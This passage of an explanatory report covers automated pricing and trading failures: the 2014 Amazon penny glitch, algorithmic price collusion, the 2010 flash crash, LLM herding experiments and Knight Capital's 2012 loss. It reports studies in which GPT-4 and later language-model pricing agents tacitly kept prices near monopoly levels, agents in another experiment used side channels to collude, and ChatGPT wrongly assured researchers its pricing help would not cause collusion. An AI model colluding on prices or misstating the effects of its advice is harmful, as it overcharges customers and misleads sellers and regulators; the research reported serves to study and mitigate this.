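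RepricerExpress stopped sending wrong prices to Amazon within about an hour of the first report, according to its chief executive's statement in ChannelX (2014). Wrong prices already on the site took longer to remove. According to company emails that Channel 4 News quotes in *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), staff were still looking for the cause at 9:33 p.m., were restoring the original prices at 11:08, and had largely finished early on Saturday.

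Amazon canceled most of the orders. Sellers' losses depended largely on whether they or Amazon packed the goods. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* explains that orders already shipped would stand, and at that time of year these included most of the orders handled by Amazon's warehouses. Sellers who packed their own orders could cancel them if they noticed the price before the next dispatch. The retailer Go2Games had shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for £146.59. Derry Daily's *Derry Company in More Trouble Over 1p Amazon Pricing Error* (2014) reports that Amazon told sellers it would not reimburse them.

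Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) attributed the fault to a self-reinforcing loop, which would make it like the fly book's, except that prices fell instead of rising. The company didn't confirm this in its statement, which said only that incorrect prices went to Amazon. On that evidence, it was a component failure accident, because one program failed and the orders and shipments followed predictably. Some people had predicted it. A similar fault had reportedly hit about 100 merchants in 2012, and the week before this one, Amazon UK had announced stricter price limits to take effect on January 14, 2015.

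Amazon already had alerts for suspicious prices, but sellers could switch them off. According to RepricerExpress's *Additional Safety Measures to Avoid Amazon Pricing Errors*, the new rule ended the blanket opt-out. Sellers had to set a minimum and maximum price for each product or accept default limits based on its past prices. If a price falls outside the limits, Amazon removes the listing, according to *Potential pricing errors*, a help page for Repricer.com users. This is safer than holding the price at the limit, because nothing sells while the seller works out what went wrong.

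Later complaints on Amazon's seller forum show how quickly a low price can now lead to losses. In *Bots Exploit 1-Minute Pricing Error*, a seller describes listing a £599 product at £10 for one minute to compare Amazon's fees, and losing stock to automated buyers. The seller made the mistake, but automated buying can also remove the safeguard that made the fly book's price harmless, which was that a person had to decide whether to buy.

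### Programs that settle on high prices

A $23.7 million paperback is obviously mispriced, but pricing programs can also settle on prices that look ordinary and are still too high for customers.

The economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues demonstrated this in a 2020 experiment, described in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Simulated firms sold similar products that cost 1 each to supply. With two firms, the competitive price was 1.47, which both charge if each maximizes its profit in a single round given the other's price. A monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92. Each firm set its price using Q-learning, which estimates the long-run profit from each possible price and improves the estimates by trial and error. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. After enough training, they kept prices above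 the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and this punishment faded over several rounds.

Fast responses help to keep such prices high. Imagine two gas stations that each earn €100 an hour at a high price. One cuts its price and earns €150 an hour until the other matches it, after which both earn €60. If the rival takes a day to respond, the cut brings in an extra €1,200, which 30 hours of lower profits then cancel out. If the rival responds in ten minutes, the cut brings in only about €8 extra, which is lost in less than a quarter of an hour. Tight coupling between the rivals therefore keeps prices steady by making a cut unprofitable, whereas shorter cycles would have made the book's prices climb faster.

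Real gas stations in Germany show something similar. Pricing software that its makers describe as AI became widely available there in 2017. The country publishes detailed station prices, but no public list shows which stations bought the software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which ones had adopted it from sudden changes in their behavior. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, list the four signs: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors, how it responded to crude oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these shifted within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

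Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit. To account for this, the researchers used how widely each station's brand had adopted the software, which should reflect decisions at headquarters more than conditions at one station. Adoption raised margins by about 15 percent, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, in which case they rose by almost 40 percent. Adopters in those markets became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut, but not to a price rise.

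In a preliminary 2020 draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues found that margins began to rise only about a year after stations adopted the software. This suggests the programs learned to avoid competing, since software that couldn't compete would have raised margins from the start. The case is strong but circumstantial. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software, didn't know whether neighboring stations used the same product, and say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any company.

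### Language models as pricing agents

Some economists doubted the relevance of Q-learning because it needs long, costly training and competitors can exploit it. Language models are already trained, so Fish and colleagues put them in the same simulated market. In each of 300 rounds, two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 received up to 100 rounds of past prices and their own sales and profits, wrote notes for their next turn, and set a price. They were instructed to maximize long-run profit. They could communicate only through prices and were not told that the competitor was also a program.

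The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. Prices averaged about 1.69 over the last 50 rounds with the version that mentioned undercutting. They were higher still with the version that stressed profitability, and profits there were close to a monopolist's. The instructions also discouraged the agents from exceeding a price ceiling, but it was more than twice the monopoly price, so it made no difference. The kind of cap that would have stopped the fly book's price from climbing can't prevent this overpricing, because the harmful price is well inside any range that a seller would think reasonable.

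Part of the explanation is in the agents' notes. Those written under the profitability instructions mentioned price wars more often, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether the notes affected the price, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent continue. The agent then charged substantially more. This is better evidence than a model's own account of its reasons. But the phrase "price war" appeared in only 239 of some 88,000 sentences, so fear of price wars is probably not the only cause.

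The behavior persists in newer models. When the team reran the profitability version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices averaged 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Profits rose less, to about 43 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

Two other papers from 2026 report different results on how easily a seller or regulator could prevent collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of identical agents that valued future profits kept prices high, while mixing different kinds of agent weakened the effect. A plain instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down to between $1.03 and $1.05, which was close to cost and below the competitive level. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found that a warning in the instructions to DeepSeek-V3.1 lowered prices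 but left them above the competitive level. Charging the agents for the legal damages they could expect to pay brought prices near that level, and adding a new competitor brought them lower still.

The difference may come from the models or from the wording. Either way, a shopkeeper who writes a few lines of instructions can't tell what pricing policy will result. If many shopkeepers use the same model, they may all get the same policy without knowing it. Reid and colleagues describe this problem of shared flaws in teams of agents.

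All these experiments use simple markets with few sellers, and some of what they leave out would probably make matters worse. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarizes work by Affonso on markets where customers also use AI agents to shop. In those markets, the platform and the sellers each learned to exploit the shopping agents' biases, and their strategies reinforced each other without any agreement.

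### Whether a high price is an error

The booksellers would have agreed that $23.7 million was a mistake, but a gas station owner whose margins have gone up by 40 percent would not call the higher prices a mistake. The software did what the owner wanted. Nothing failed, so by Perrow's definitions there was no accident of either kind. Customers pay the higher prices and have no competitive price to compare them with.

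It isn't clearly an error under competition law either. Clark and Ershov point out that authorities usually look for communication between competitors, so a company that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the law in most jurisdictions. But US officials have begun to press companies to understand their pricing tools. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in a 2026 speech, quoted by Fish and colleagues, that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Even a careful merchant could be misled, though. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether its pricing help would lead to collusion, it said no, although GPT-4 agents had done something very like colluding in their experiment.

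High prices that suit the sellers can therefore last much longer than a spiral. The fly book's spiral lasted weeks at most before someone reset the price. In Germany, the software spread in 2017, but the first draft of the study that detected its effect came about three years later, and that study needed a national database of prices. Clark and Ershov suggest testing pricing programs before companies use them, by having a simulated rival cut its price and checking whether the program retaliates. With language models, testers would have to repeat the test for each new model and each change to the instructions, since either can change the price.

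## The 2010 flash crash and the case of AI traders

The two booksellers' programs reacted to each other about once a day, but trading programs in financial markets react in a fraction of a second. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No economic news explained either move. The program that regulators put at the center of this "flash crash" followed a fixed rule and involved no AI, though outside analysts have never seen the rules the other programs followed.

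### From 2:32 to 3:00 p.m.

Two US regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staff published a joint report about five months after the crash, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of it.

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract worth a little over $50,000 at the time, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors were nervous that day about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. These offers are the market's slack, because sellers have to use them up before the price falls far.

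At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. The company had made an earlier sale partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours.

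The timeline below combines the joint report with share prices from *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), a study of trading records at millisecond intervals.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling E-minis |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
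| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| 2:49 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, trade at one cent |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes its order |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

### How selling raised the rate of selling

High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. These firms use programs to buy and resell very quickly, and they rarely hold much for long. In an article also titled *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) identified 16 such accounts among more than 15,000. Those 16 did about a third of E-mini trading on the three days before the crash.

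By 2:41 the high-frequency traders had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, and they began to sell the excess. There were few other buyers, so they sold largely to one another, passing the same contracts around in what the regulators' staff called a "hot potato" effect. In the last 15 seconds before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but their net holdings grew by only about 200.

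All of this counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster. A simplified formula shows the loop:

volume next minute = other trading + 0.09 × *h* × volume this minute

Here *h* is the number of times each contract the program sells changes hands, including the program's own sale. The loop gain is 0.09 × *h*. If the first buyer keeps the contract, *h* is 1, the gain is 0.09, and the program raises total volume by about 10 percent. If each contract changes hands five times, the gain is 0.45 and volume settles at 1.8 times its normal level. Above eleven times, the gain passes 1 and volume grows every minute until the order is complete or the buyers run out.

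Whether a 9 percent share was cautious depended on *h*, which the fund couldn't control or see. The booksellers had the same problem with each other's multipliers. A rule to stop selling below a certain price would have broken the loop, and a similar rule would have worked for the booksellers.

The fund's selling can't be the whole explanation, however. Its program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or 2,700 a minute. Once buyers had come back after the pause, it sold the other 40,000 in less than six minutes, at around 7,000 a minute, and prices still rose fast. Before the pause, long-term investors had sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors had bought, and other traders had to hold the difference. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days they studied, and slower intermediaries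 never held more than 1,500.

### Five seconds on one exchange

The pause came from an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade. Many investors leave stop orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a chosen level, and each sale can set off the next. The safeguard halts trading when a cascade of these orders would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points, which was a little over half a percent that afternoon. During the halt, traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. An auction then sets a new starting price.

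By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. The five-second pause in trading was too short for a person to work out what was going on, but it gave programs time to react. It also let orders collect, so that sellers could meet all the available buyers at once instead of the few present at any one instant. The joint report found that some of the selling pressure eased during the pause and more buyers appeared. Automation had made the fall faster, but it also stopped the fall in the futures market sooner than any official could have.

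The pause applied only to futures, and the fall had already spread. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, had been buying cheap E-minis while selling the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their selling pushed those prices down too. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, describes the disruption spreading across markets within minutes.

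At about 2:45, many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares stopped doing so. Their systems were built to pause when prices moved suddenly, so that staff could investigate. The staff had to decide whether the prices were real or a data error, and some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. A significant number withdrew altogether. Meanwhile, brokers that usually fill small investors' orders themselves sent most of those orders to the exchanges, where they competed for the few buyers left.

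Some orders to sell at the best available price then reached stub quotes. Firms post these quotes at absurd prices, such as a penny or $100,000, only to satisfy a rule that they must always quote a price. Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and was back at $39.51 a minute later. Many of the worst trades came from stop orders that small investors had placed to limit their losses.

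Shares reached their worst prices about four minutes after 2:45, but firms needed up to fifteen minutes to check their data and return to trading. The slowest firms were therefore ready about eleven minutes after the worst prices. The market-wide trading halts never triggered, and regulators added pauses for individual stocks only after the crash.

### Undoing the trades

That evening the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator canceled every trade made at a price 60 percent or more away from the security's 2:40 price. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. An exchange can reverse a trade because it is a record, so this buffer could work even after the harm was done. Amazon couldn't do the same for the sellers whose goods it had already shipped. But the cutoff was arbitrary, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that many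 more trades at badly depressed prices were not canceled.

The prospect of cancellation also gave firms a reason to stay out of the market during the crash. Suppose a share worth $40 drops to $10, and a firm buys it and sells it at $30 as the price recovers, expecting to make $20. If the exchange cancels the purchase, which was 75 percent below the normal price, but not the sale, which was only 25 percent below, the firm has sold a share it doesn't own. It then has to buy a replacement at $40 and loses $10. Firms told investigators that they had weighed this risk, and many complained that the cancellation process was opaque. The regulators later adopted clearer rules, fixed in advance, for cancelling trades.

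### The dispute over causes

The official account drew wide criticism. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange contested it, according to Fortune (2016), and the market data firm Nanex argued that the fund had never submitted orders that would execute immediately. If so, the fund was an unlikely culprit, because its orders would have waited for buyers instead of pushing the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who obtained the fund's trading records, found that about half of its orders were market orders, which execute at once.

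Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. In their own *The Flash Crash*, they present evidence that arbitrage broke down, so the fund could sell only to buyers in one market. According to a summary in INSEAD Knowledge, prices for the same stocks drifted apart across exchanges just before the crash, and the stocks where this happened first were the first to collapse. This complicates the picture of tight coupling, because the fall spread from futures to shares through the links between markets, but those links may also have failed to bring buyers the other way.

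Many people suspected high-frequency traders of causing the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether these traders behaved differently during it by comparing changes in their holdings with changes in price, second by second. The pattern was the same as on the three previous days. Slower intermediaries changed their behavior, but they kept the contracts they had bought until after the pause. The finding is more credible because it draws on every E-mini account, but it doesn't independently confirm the official report, which relied partly on an early version of the same research.

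In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before they are filled. Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. His orders were far from the current price, and they found almost no relationship between orders that far away and later price movements. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge sentenced him in January 2020 to a year of home detention, after prosecutors asked for leniency because he had helped them catch others.

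Aldrich and colleagues find the official explanation consistent with their data, but they question whether the pause produced the recovery. Reports of SPY trades arrived later and later as the crash went on. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as late, and prices began to recover almost immediately. Traders may have come back because they could now tell old prices from new ones. The pause and the labeling happened so close together that the pause might also have been necessary but not sufficient for the recovery. The regulators' staff didn't think data delays were the main cause, and Aldrich and colleagues call their explanation preliminary. The recovery is the most famous success credited to an automatic trading halt, but it is a single case with at least two possible explanations.

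### Whether it was a normal accident

Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, argue that the 2010 flash crash arose from tight coupling and interactive complexity. They and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews in the industry. Trading programs monitor the same lists of orders and respond to each other faster than people can intervene, which is tight coupling. Each firm keeps its rules secret, so nobody can predict the combined effect, which is interactive complexity. Their best evidence is that the firms' own trading pauses made the crash worse. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together the pauses removed the buyers on whom every firm relied.

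The futures half of the crash is a doubtful fit for Perrow's theory. A company sold a huge number of contracts without a price limit in a thin market, and the price fell. A trader could have predicted the direction, if not the speed, so it looks like a component failure accident in which the component was a badly chosen selling program. The stock market half fits much better. Sensible trading pauses, late data, rerouted orders, stub quotes and the fear of canceled trades combined so that shares in a healthy company sold for a cent, minutes after the futures had begun to recover.

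Perrow's definition of a normal accident requires failures, and the flash crash had few. The New York Stock Exchange's data system fell behind, but the pauses, the rerouting and the quotes all worked as their designers intended. Calling the crash a normal accident therefore means counting designs that cause harm only in combination as failures. That stretches the definition, but it seems reasonable, and it matters for AI agents because a company that tested each agent separately would find nothing wrong.

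Perrow denied that the 2008 financial crisis was a normal accident, because he blamed it on wrongdoing by financiers. The same reasoning would exclude the flash crash if Sarao had caused it, which is another reason the evidence about his orders matters. Min and Borch also cite estimates of about fourteen small flash crashes every trading day. These estimates are little evidence either way on whether flash crashes are normal accidents, because Perrow's "normal" doesn't mean frequent.

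### Whether AI traders follow the herd

Some trading firms have since replaced fixed rules with machine learning. Tyler Capital, a London firm that Min and Borch studied, has relied on it entirely since 2014, and its system learns trading strategies from data. Language models are newer to trading, and most evidence about them comes from laboratory experiments.

One worry is herding, in which traders ignore what they know and copy what others do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran in 2009 with 32 financial professionals. An asset starts at a price of 50 and will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70 percent of the time. Traders also see the price and what earlier traders did. In each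 of eight rounds, they state what they would do with either signal. The experimenter then picks one trader to trade, and the price adjusts.

Four language models replaced the professionals: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. On average, the models followed their own signal in 61 percent of decisions, compared with 46 percent for the professionals. Their rates ranged from 37 percent for the older Claude to 98 percent for Llama.

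In a second version of the game, there is only a 15 percent chance that an event has changed the asset's value from 50. Traders who receive a signal know that an event has occurred, but the market maker, who sets the price, does not. The market maker therefore raises the price too slowly after a run of purchases, and a trader can profit by joining in. Hansen and Lee (2026) presented results for this version at a conference of the Bank of Finland and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system.

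| Share of decisions | Professionals | AI, original instructions | AI, told how to maximize profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed the herd | 6% | 0% | 47% |

With the original instructions, the models never herded, but only because they made a mistake. In one session, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude reasoned that a blue signal meant a 30 percent chance that the asset would be worth 100, so it valued the asset at 30 and concluded that it should sell. It ignored the evidence from the other traders' purchases. The correct estimate was 83 even with a blue signal, so the profitable choice was to buy.

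When Hansen and Lee explained to the models how to use this evidence, the models herded in nearly half of their decisions and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15. Hansen and Lee recognize that a bank would want to trade with the models that got the explanation. Herding also became the profitable choice in 82 percent of decisions, up from 37 percent, perhaps because each purchase gave the next agent more reason to buy.

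So the result that AI herds less than people holds only when the models are left uninstructed. The professionals didn't herd much either, so AI had little room to improve on them. The instructed models' kind of herding can be useful because it moves prices toward the right value faster, but it can also concentrate trades at one moment and make prices overshoot.

Another test changed only the colors of the signals, which should not have affected the trades. With green for good news and red for bad, the models followed their signals 99 percent of the time. With the colors reversed, that fell to 51 percent, and in a quarter of decisions they did the opposite of what the signal implied. In a real market, a data supplier might cause similar errors by changing a label.

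Hansen and Lee say they weren't trying to simulate a realistic market. One agent trades at a time, nobody has to sell, and buyers can't disappear, so the experiment leaves out most of what went wrong in 2010. The AI models are also several generations old.

### Markets made up of AI agents

*LLM Trading*, by Henning, Ojha and colleagues, tested language models in an experimental market well known for producing bubbles and crashes with human players. The models traded an asset whose true value they could calculate. Some markets used a single model for every trader, and others mixed different models. Prices mostly stayed near the true value. An earlier version, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), reported that GPT-3.5 did inflate prices without a clear crash, and that Mistral and Grok 2 produced modest run-ups. Hansen and Lee point out that the agents had full information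 about expected dividends and interest rates, which makes the true value easy to compute. Investors on the afternoon of May 6 had no comparable information about the value of what they were trading.

Two papers from April 2026 are less reassuring. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) simulated a market populated only by AI traders and found that they showed many of the biases of human investors but acted on their forecasts more directly. A person who expects prices to fall may still hesitate to sell, and trading by AI removes this unplanned buffer. The paper suggests that regulators could require "cognitive guardrails" in the agents' instructions. The color test is a reason for caution about this proposal, since it shows how much small changes in wording can alter a model's behavior.

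*Machine Spirits* (2026) found that different models trade very differently and concluded that researchers need to study mixed populations, not one model at a time. If so, a market's stability could depend on which models are popular and could change when many firms upgrade at once.

Unlike the pricing programs in Calvano's experiment, none of these agents learned from their profits over thousands of rounds. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators with private information about an asset, each controlled by a program that did learn this way. A competitive speculator trades heavily on good information, which quickly moves the price to the right level and uses up the profit. The programs learned to trade less heavily without communicating, and all of them earned more than they would have in competition.

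The programs came to collude in two ways. In markets with little random trading and many investors who ignore information, each program learned to treat an unexpected price move as a sign that a rival had stopped colluding, and to punish the rival by trading aggressively. This doesn't work in a noisy market, where a program can't distinguish the effect of a rival's trades from chance. Under other conditions, the programs colluded because they shared a flaw in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call "over-pruning bias." A program that tried an aggressive strategy and got a bad result by chance dropped the strategy, so it didn't find out that the strategy was usually profitable.

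Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires agreement or intent. That is a fair objection to the word, and possibly to the legal claim, but other investors are still harmed because they trade at prices that contain less information than they should. As with the German gas stations, nothing crashes, and the firms using the algorithms have no reason to complain.

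### What economists and regulators expect

Danielsson and Uthemann argued in 2024 that AI will probably make future crises more intense because it responds to shocks quickly. They and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, also warned that firms may come to rely on similar models and so make similar trades. In 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the related problem of market concentration. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2024 that herding was among the most frequently cited risks of generative AI in capital markets. Hansen and Lee, who summarize these positions, stress that their own results concern only herding.

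That distinction matters because traders can move together without copying one another. Suppose 100 funds each get an independent signal that is right 70 percent of the time. About 70 funds trade one way and 30 the other, so most can trade with one another, and the majority is almost never wrong. If all 100 instead read the same news with the same model, which is also right 70 percent of the time, they all trade the same way. They are all wrong 30 percent of the time, and they always have to find buyers or sellers outside the group. Each fund would still score perfectly on Hansen and Lee's test, because it followed its own signal and not the other funds' trades.

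Shared methods for managing risk could have the same effect. A 2023 paper quoted in Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) argues that the incentive to act as others do, which drives bank runs and fire sales, will probably strengthen as AI spreads the best available methods. The firms' pauses in 2010 were an early example of a good method that did harm because so many firms used it. A 2023 Bank of England staff blog post, also quoted by Axios, adds that when many firms trade with opaque models, neither they nor their supervisors can easily predict the effect on markets.

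Automated trading also has benefits. Hansen and Lee think agents that rely on their own information could produce fewer bubbles and more varied reactions to news. Automated traders make it easier to buy and sell on ordinary days. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries did about 45 percent of E-mini trading on the three days before the crash. But they didn't become willing to hold more contracts when sellers needed them to, and AI traders with similar limits on their holdings would also be most useful when markets are calm.

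Faster decisions could help in a crash too. An agent handling the fund's order could have detected the price collapse and slowed down, though a simple price limit would have done this more reliably. Agents could have helped more in the stock market, where staff needed up to fifteen minutes to establish that their data was sound and the prices were wrong. Agents that could check this in a minute might have brought buyers back before Accenture's shares fell to one cent. But if most firms had used the same model and it had classified the data as unreliable, nearly all the buyers would have left together, including those who stayed in 2010 because their own staff had reached a different conclusion.

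## Knight Capital, 2012, and ways to halt automated trading

On August 1, 2012, a single American brokerage, Knight Capital, lost more than $460 million when its software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market over about 45 minutes. The flash crash, by contrast, involved many firms' programs reacting to one another. Knight's software followed fixed rules and did not use AI. Staff had to find the fault while the software was still trading, and one of their repairs made the problem worse.

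### The eighth server

Knight did about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, filled each customer's order by sending a series of smaller orders to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to Power Peg, a SMARS function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to stop sending orders, and never retested it.

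In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician installed the code in stages and missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

At 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began emailing a group of employees about an error, "Power Peg disabled." It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

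After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending small orders long after it had filled the originals. The 212 customer orders that server processed led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight did more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

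### A repair that spread the fault

Senior staff saw the positions piling up at the opening. The trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. Unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic limit could have stopped the router almost at once. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a monitoring program that gave no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

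The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is usually a sensible response to a fault that appears just after it, but these servers still had Power Peg, and without the new code the flag switched on the faulty function there too. If the servers received equal numbers of orders, the faulty code had been receiving one-eighth of them and now received them all.

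An AI agent could easily make the same repair, and sooner. The safer first step was to disconnect the router, which required no diagnosis, but Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to do that. Letting an agent disconnect the router would be less risky than letting it change the router's code. This isn't true of every system, since disconnecting a hospital's records or a power station can itself do harm.

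Knight had 89 minutes between the first email and the market's opening, which was enough time to respond, but it had assigned no one to read the messages. Once the market opened, it had almost no time because there was no buffer between the router and the market. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes.

By Perrow's definition, this was a normal accident. The abandoned function, the moved counter, the reused flag and the missed server combined in a way that nobody at Knight had foreseen, and the repair then interacted with all of them. But it is weak evidence for his claim that such accidents will happen however careful people are. The SEC found that Knight could have prevented the accident by having a second person check the installation, or by having a procedure for acting on the emails. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks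 mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether others needed limits. Perrow did not count Bhopal and Chernobyl as normal accidents because they involved large, avoidable mistakes, and he might have excluded Knight for the same reason.

### Where to put the stop

A halt adds to the time margin by postponing further harm while people work out what has happened. Halts can apply at three levels, shown here with the main American rules.

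| Control | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade risk check, run by the broker | An order exceeds the firm's capital limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or looks like a duplicate | The order never reaches the market |
| Price band on a single share | The price moves too far from its average over the past five minutes, usually by 5 or 10 percent, and stays there for 15 seconds | Trading in that share pauses for five minutes |
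| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close | All trading stops for 15 minutes at the first two levels, and for the rest of the day at the third |

Price bands are wider for low-priced shares, and in 2015 they were twice as wide near the start and end of the day. Late in the afternoon, a market decline that reaches only the first or second level doesn't trigger the market-wide halt.

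Other countries use different rules. Euronext, which runs several European exchanges, has price limits called collars. If an order would breach a collar, the exchange may fill part of it within the limits and continue trading, or it may halt trading in the share and restart it with an auction (*Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, 2026).

A market-wide halt could not have caught Knight's error, because the firm was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts, which was unlikely to make the index fall. Price bands on individual stocks would have paused trading in some of the 37 stocks that moved the most. Only a check inside the firm could have stopped all of the trading.

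An SEC rule adopted in 2010 already required such a check, and Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm complied. In its review, the department mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. One control did limit the prices of orders, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the opening, as all 212 had. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

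### More than a thousand halts in one day

When American share prices plunged at the opening on Monday, August 24, 2015, the market-wide halt did not trigger, partly because of out-of-date prices. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the summary of an SEC staff study, the New York Stock Exchange opened its shares partly by hand on volatile days. By 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies. The official index used Friday's closing prices for the others, so it never showed a fall of more than 5.2 percent. SPY, the fund that tracks the same index, was down 7.8 percent. The safeguard relied on a reading that didn't show the actual state of the system, as with the indicator light at Three Mile Island.

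Investors may not have lost much from the lack of a halt. SPY had climbed back above its opening price by 9:40, and a 15-minute halt would have kept people from trading during the recovery.

The pauses in single securities had the opposite problem, because there were so many. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they can't do this reliably when some of those shares haven't started trading that day, or when trading in the fund or in those shares is paused. Pausing one security to give traders time to think can therefore remove information they need to price another.

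It is harder to show that the pauses caused the mispricing. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), by the consultancy Cornerstone Research, compares three funds that track the S&P 500. SPY and a Vanguard fund followed the futures price fairly closely, and the gap between their buying and selling prices was about six times as wide as usual. The third fund, from iShares, was paused twice, and between the pauses its gap widened to more than 250 times the average and its price moved far from the futures price.

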